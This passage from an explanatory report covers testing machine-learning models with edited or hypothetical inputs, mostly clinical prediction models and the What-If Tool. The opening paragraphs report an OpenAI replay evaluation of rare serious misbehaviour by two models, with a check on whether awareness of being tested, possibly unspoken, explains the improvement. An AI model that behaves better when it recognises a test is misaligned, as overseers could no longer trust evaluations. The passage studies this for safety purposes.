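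OpenAI considers this comparison more informative than the gap between 0.76% awareness in the original tasks and 9.6% in the replays. Several models produced the originals, so that gap reflects a change of model as well as a change from real to simulated tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 2.8% on the same replays supports this reading, because it shows how much the rate depends on the model.

The test needed many tasks because serious misbehaviour was rare. GPT-6 Astra had 34 runs at level 3, or 0.063%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. In a test of 1,000 tasks, each model would be expected to have only about one such run. Even with 54,218 tasks, the counts are small enough that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to about 70%, if the runs are independent.

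OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being tested could explain the improvement. When it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%, compared with 53% before. So the improvement was not just due to the newer model mentioning tests more often. The check can't rule out that a model recognised a replay without mentioning it.

The same approach would suit a health chatbot. A hospital could take real messages from patients who had agreed to it, remove their names, and have a new model write the next reply. The messages would contain real spelling mistakes, missing facts and odd emphasis, and a doctor could judge the replies. But the test can't realistically continue past that one reply, because a patient who got a different answer would have written something different afterwards. To test a longer conversation, somebody has to invent the patient's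 responses.

Recorded messages can't include patients who have never written in, so testers invent cases. A compromise is to take a real conversation and change one detail, such as the patient's age or the drug they take, leaving the rest of the text as untidy as it was. The tester can then mix the edited conversations with untouched ones and ask a judge to pick out the edited ones. If the judge does better than chance, reading the edited conversations it caught should show which edits look artificial.

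## Following up a surprising answer

When a participant in the study by Ngai and colleagues lowered a patient's weight and the predicted diabetes risk went up, there were at least four possible explanations. The interface might have sent the model the wrong numbers, the edited record might have described a patient who could not exist, or the model might have learned a false pattern or a true one that nobody expected. Each explanation needs a different response, so it helps to find out which one applies before reporting a fault.

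### Eight checks

This table lists the quick checks first. If one of them explains the odd answer, the tester can skip to counting the patients affected. The data pipeline is the series of programs that turns source records into the features a model receives.

| Check | What to do | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoding | Print the numbers that the model received and compare them with the intended patient. | If they differ, the answer is about some other patient. Correct the test and run it again. |
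| 2. Plausibility | Apply the hard rules and a distance score. | If the values contradict one another, the result only shows how the system handles bad input. |
| 3. Nearby values | Move each edited value a little in both directions. | An odd answer at a single value suggests a special code or a filled-in gap. An odd answer over a wide range suggests a pattern that the model learned. |
| 4. Closest real records | Compare the labels of similar patients with the prediction. | Labels that contradict the prediction point to an error, and labels that support it point to a real pattern. If no record is close, the model is extrapolating. |
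| 5. Other random seeds | Retrain the model five or ten times and run the same case. | If the answers differ widely, the training data did not determine the answer. If they agree, the cause is probably in the data, the code or the type of model. |
| 6. Data pipeline | Follow the feature from its source to the model, both in training and in live use. | A step that drops, swaps or changes values by mistake is a bug. |
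| 7. Patients affected | Count the real cases in which the fault changes the prediction. | The count shows how urgent the repair is. |
| 8. Labelled cases | Collect outcomes for patients of this kind. | The outcomes confirm or refute the suspicion. |

A surprising answer can be a real fault even if most retrained models don't repeat it. Suppose that nine of ten retrained models give an ordinary answer and only the model in use gives the odd one. The hospital's patients still get their scores from the model in use, so the fault affects them. Switching to another seed may remove it and introduce a different fault elsewhere.

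A surprising prediction can match the labels and still be unsafe to act on. Pneumonia patients with asthma did have a low risk in the records, as the model predicted, but only because they had received better care.

### A flat curve in the What-If Tool

Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher at a large technology company who wanted to know how different features affected a model already in production. The researcher loaded a random sample of 2,000 test records, edited some values by hand and then looked at sweeps. One feature should have had a large effect, but its curve was completely flat for every record the researcher looked at.

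A flat curve can be harmless, for instance if the feature doesn't help the model predict. In this case, the researcher read the code and found a long-standing bug that stopped the feature from reaching the model in live use. Engineers call this training-serving skew, a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and in use.

A tester can often locate such a bug without reading much code. They can send two inputs that differ only in the suspect feature to the trained model directly, then to the live service. If the model's two scores differ but the service's are the same, the feature is being lost somewhere between the request and the model. If the two inputs get the same score in both places, the model itself probably ignores the feature, at least for those values.

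Retraining with other seeds would not have helped here, because nothing was wrong with the training. The fault probably affected every live prediction, and measuring the error with the training code would not have revealed it.

### A dip at the average glucose value

The dip in predicted risk that Krause and colleagues found at the average glucose value came from missing measurements, which the software had replaced with the average. The plausibility check would not have caught this problem, because an average glucose level is very plausible. Trying nearby values would have revealed the dip, since the predicted risk was higher on both sides.

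The strongest clue was the histogram under the curve in Prospector. It showed that most patients had exactly the average value. Laboratory results vary, so finding the same value in thousands of patients suggests that a program filled it in. The next step is to find the line of code that fills in missing values. Retrained models would probably all have shown the dip, because its cause was in the data.

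It is less obvious which patients such a dip harms. In a made-up example, 6,000 patients have no glucose measurement, and 5% of them develop diabetes. Another 50 patients have a measured value that happens to equal the average, and 12% of them develop it. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will learn a risk of about

(6,000 × 5% + 50 × 12%) / 6,050 ≈ 5.1%

This is nearly right for the 6,000 patients with missing values but less than half the true risk for the 50 who were measured. A separate column that records whether the value was missing would let the model distinguish the two groups. To confirm the fault, a tester should compare predictions with outcomes for the 50 measured patients only, because the close match across all 6,050 would hide it.

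### Two discoveries that came from real records

Wexler and colleagues report two more discoveries, both made without invented cases. One came from comparing two models' predictions for recorded patients, and the other from comparing real records with each other.

A software engineer had two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier measurement, the time since then and some other features. The older version's predictions were almost always higher than the newer version's, so the engineer plotted the label against the earlier measurement for each version's training data. In the older data, the label was almost always higher than the earlier measurement. The engineer had not expected this pattern, and it did not appear in the newer data. The code that built the older dataset had swapped the first and last measurements.

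If a patient's value had fallen from 80 to 70, for example, the older model would have learned to predict 80 from 70. The same code had built the training, validation and test sets, so the error on held-out data looked reasonable. In the engineer's words, "The model was just solving a different problem." An invented patient could also have exposed this, but only if somebody had known that the measurement tends to fall and had written that down.

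A group of MIT students made the second discovery while studying stop-and-frisk practices in Boston. They used police records of more than 150,000 encounters between 2011 and 2015 to train a linear model that predicted whether an officer would search or frisk the person. Its features included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the time and place, and the officer's identity. The students had not planned to look closely at the officer, but when they used the What-If Tool to find the most similar encounter with the opposite prediction, often only the officer differed, apart from the date and time. They concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than the person's age, gender or race.

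The nearest records are good evidence that the officer's identity could change a prediction, but weaker evidence that it mattered most. The tool's default distance adds very little when two records differ in a category with many values. With 500 equally active officers, a different officer would add only 0.002, so the nearest encounter would tend to involve a different officer whether or not officers mattered much to the prediction. The students also looked at encounters with scores close to 0.5, where a small change is enough to reverse the prediction. They ignored the date and time in the comparison, although the model used both as features.

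A tester could follow up with hypothetical inputs by taking a few hundred random encounters, swapping only the officer, and comparing the average change in log-odds with the change from swapping only race or only age. Even a large effect would need careful interpretation, because an officer's identity may also indicate the officer's unit and usual duties. Any effect would be a finding about the students' model, which imitates the department's recorded decisions.

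These cases show that people have found serious faults this way, but not how often it works, because the What-If Tool's developers selected the cases and don't report how many users found nothing or pursued a false alarm.

### How many alarms to expect by chance

Suppose that a tester flags every edit that moves the score by more than some tolerance, and that 5% of harmless edits exceed it. If the tester tries 100 harmless edits, the expected number of false alarms is

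100 × 0.05 = 5

If 100 edits are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Someone who drags ten sliders through ten positions each makes 100 edits in a few minutes, probably without counting them, and is almost certain to see something odd.

Real faults are mixed in with the false alarms. If 4 of the 100 edits touch a real fault and the test catches all of them, the other 96 produce about five false alarms. Fewer than half of the roughly nine alarms are worth pursuing, and at first they look the same as the rest.

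A stricter tolerance reduces false alarms but misses smaller faults. If only 0.05% of harmless edits exceed it, the chance of any false alarm in 100 tries drops to about 5%. It is usually better to use the first round to find suspicious edits, then repeat each one on 20 new base records. A harmless edit would set off about one alarm across the 20 records, and four or more only 1.6% of the time. Rerunning the original case doesn't help, because most models of tabular data return exactly the same score.

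These probabilities assume that the alarms are independent. Alarms from a hundred edits to a single patient's record are not, since an unusual patient may set off thirty alarms or none. Spreading the edits over many patients' records makes the count easier to interpret.

### How many patients a fault affects

A fault that affects 1 patient in 2,000 sounds negligible. In a hospital system that sees 40,000 patients a year, it affects

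40,000 / 2,000 = 20 patients a year

If the surprising answer changes the treatment decision for a quarter of these twenty patients a year, that is five patients. How soon the model needs fixing depends on what happens to them. The fix can wait for the next version if they have unnecessary blood tests, but not if the model misses their heart attacks.

The rate has to come from real records. Counting doesn't require labels, so the tester can use every record in the archive, including those of recent patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet. If a repaired model exists, the simplest method is to run both versions on all the records and count the decisions that differ. Otherwise, the tester can search for records that meet the conditions, such as a BMI below 20 with glucose above 150.

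Estimates from small counts are imprecise. If 5 of 10,000 records meet the conditions, the best estimate is 20 patients a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 47. If 100 of 200,000 records meet them, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 16 and 24.

### Collecting labelled cases

The last check needs outcomes, and with 20 such patients a year there won't be many, but they can be enough to confirm a large error. Suppose the model gives each of 20 patients a 10% risk of dying. If the model is right, about two deaths would be expected, five or more would occur about 4% of the time, and eight or more about 0.04% of the time. Eight deaths would therefore be strong evidence that the model underestimates the risk.

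A smaller error is much harder to confirm. If the true risk is 20%, twice the predicted risk, the chance of seeing five or more deaths is only 37%. A hospital that saw three deaths could not tell whether the model was right. It would have to wait several years or ask other hospitals for their records.

The tester should also search for these patients by their features, without looking at their outcomes. It is best to leave out the records that first raised the suspicion, because any group of patients noticed for its strange outcomes will seem to confirm that something is wrong.

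### What people learn from moving sliders

All these checks rely on someone noticing that an answer is odd and interpreting it sensibly. The controlled studies of interactive tools are not very encouraging about this, though most tested people making decisions with a model's help, not people looking for faults in it.

The largest study is Liu, Lai and Tan's *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), which ran three tasks with 1,296 people each. In two of them, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release. Some participants could use sliders to change a defendant's age or number of earlier arrests and see how the model's prediction changed. Others saw a fixed display of the important features or had no help.

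People in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. They made no better decisions than people with the fixed display and were just as likely to accept the model's wrong predictions. This was also true for defendants younger than any in the training data, for whom the model was about ten percentage points less accurate. But in both crime tasks, people found the model's help more useful when they had the sliders.

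In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people decide on loan applications. Each person first decided alone, then saw a prediction from a model that was right 70% of the time, after which they could change their decision. One group saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a what-if editor, and a third could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4 for the same explanations.

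| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first decision when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The groups showed no statistically significant differences in accuracy, but agreement differed significantly between the group with only the prediction and the other two. With explanations available, people gave up correct decisions far more often. Copying the model every time would have scored 70%, more than any group's average. The what-if editor was only one of the five explanations, so the study can't show how much it contributed.

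People in the chatbot group were also worse than the dashboard group at naming the features that mattered most to the model, and they did not rate their trust in it any higher. A smoother conversation left people more likely to follow the model's mistakes and less informed about it, at least with a language model that is now old.

Evidence on whether interactive tools help people understand a model is a little better. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cheng and others in which interactive explanations improved understanding. In the evaluation of *Outcome-Explorer*, participants rated the tool 6.11 on average for helping them understand the model, compared with 4.34 for a display of Shapley values, and took about as long with either. But these scores are self-ratings, and people in the loan study also felt that they understood the model. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025),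 which tested explanations of a bird-recognition model, participants found counterfactuals overwhelming but used them to clear up confusion. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the versions.

### Testing only what one expects

People who test an idea tend to choose cases that they expect to confirm it. Psychologists call this the positive test strategy, and *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) discusses how it might affect people who interpret machine learning models. Suppose a tester suspects that a model uses only glucose. Raising the glucose of five patients and seeing five higher scores is weak evidence for this, because a model that uses every feature would give the same result. A better test is to hold glucose fixed and change BMI and age, since any change in the score would show that the suspicion is wrong.

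The study by Liu and colleagues provides some indirect evidence of this. They asked people which features had most influenced their decisions. In one crime task, people who had used the interactive version named age and type of offence more often than the others did, and earlier convictions less often, although convictions were among the best predictors. In the other crime task, they named race and sex more often. The researchers think the sliders may have reinforced existing biases. But race was also among the best predictors in those data, and the survey didn't record what people had expected beforehand.

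People also test less as they go on. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied models that first estimate human-understandable concepts and then base their predictions on them. Participants often changed the concept values at first, but did so less once they had an idea of how the model worked. When the model got a concept wrong, lay participants still made about two changes per case, which suggests they could still spot visible errors. A fault without an obvious sign may get little attention if it first appears late in a session.

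A written plan probably helps with both problems. In the CheckList experiment, people with a list of abilities to test found more than twice as many bugs as people without one.

### Studies with clinicians

Clinicians know far more about patients than the volunteers in these experiments, so they might use such tools better. Studies of clinicians have so far mostly measured whether they liked or trusted what the tools showed them.

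Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for predictions about five synthetic patients: scores for each feature's contribution, optimised counterfactuals, and rules. On a scale from −2 to 2, clinicians' average agreement that an explanation had increased their trust was 0.54 for the feature scores, 0.37 for the counterfactuals and 0.30 for the rules. They could view the counterfactuals but not change them. All five patients were also considered high-risk by a clinician, so the study could not show whether the explanations would have increased trust in a wrong prediction as well.

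Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, randomly assigned 47 intensive care physicians to three versions of a system that predicts bloodstream infections. The interactive version made no difference to how often physicians agreed with the system. But they interacted with it only by typing in the patient's current values before seeing the prediction, which is closer to filling in a form than to asking what-if questions. Each group had only 15 or 16 physicians, and all the predictions were correct.

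Interviews give a better idea of what goes wrong in practice. Cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* generally found a table of what-if scenarios helpful, but several at first read its three rows as one patient's values over time. Others thought the table had too many numbers for a busy clinic. Many said the scenarios matched their clinical experience, which is reassuring, but a model can match experience for common patients and still be wrong about rare ones.

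In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians freely tried out patient scenarios. They first got used to the screen, then worked out what the model was doing, considered the risks and finally decided when to rely on it. They worried little about bias, partly because the model had learned from the same data they used. Familiarity with the data is a poor reason for confidence, since a model also learns any faults in how staff recorded them.

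Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses and doctors for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*. The clinicians wanted to be able to question the models they worked with, and warned that a model's output could give them tunnel vision. None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without sliders that vary a patient's values, so we don't yet know whether sliders help clinicians catch a model's mistakes.

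### What a report should state

A reader can't judge a surprising prediction without knowing how the tester came across it. The examples in this table are made up.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the tester chose the cases | 50 random admissions from 2025, plus 3 that the tester picked because their scores looked odd |
| How many cases the tester tried | four edits to each of the 53 records, 212 in all, with 14 alarms |
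| The plausibility check | all 212 passed the hard rules, and 9 were farther from their nearest records than 99% of held-out patients |
| The expectation set beforehand | the risk should not fall by more than 0.02 when glucose rises; written down before the first run |
| The real data that confirmed or refuted the finding | 31 recorded patients of the same kind, of whom the model expected about 3 to develop diabetes and 9 did |

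The number of cases is the easiest item to leave out. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, 212 harmless edits would produce about 11 alarms, so a total of 14 is unremarkable. A report that described only the most striking alarm would give a very different impression. In this example, the evidence of a fault comes from the 31 real patients.

Brown and colleagues created synthetic patients by picking five random records from the riskiest 5% of the training data and altering 10% of the time points in 10% of the features, in the direction that raised the risk. They kept every value within the range of the training data, and a clinician on the team checked that the patients were realistic. The range check applied to each feature separately, so only the clinician's review could have caught an impossible combination of values.

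A report should also list the surprising answers that turned out to be harmless, with the reason for each, so that the next tester doesn't have to investigate them again. When no real patients were available for comparison, the wording should stay close to what the tester observed, such as "The score falls from 0.40 to 0.25 when glucose rises from 105 to 120." Anyone with the model can check that statement, but showing that the model underestimates the risk for these patients requires data on their outcomes.
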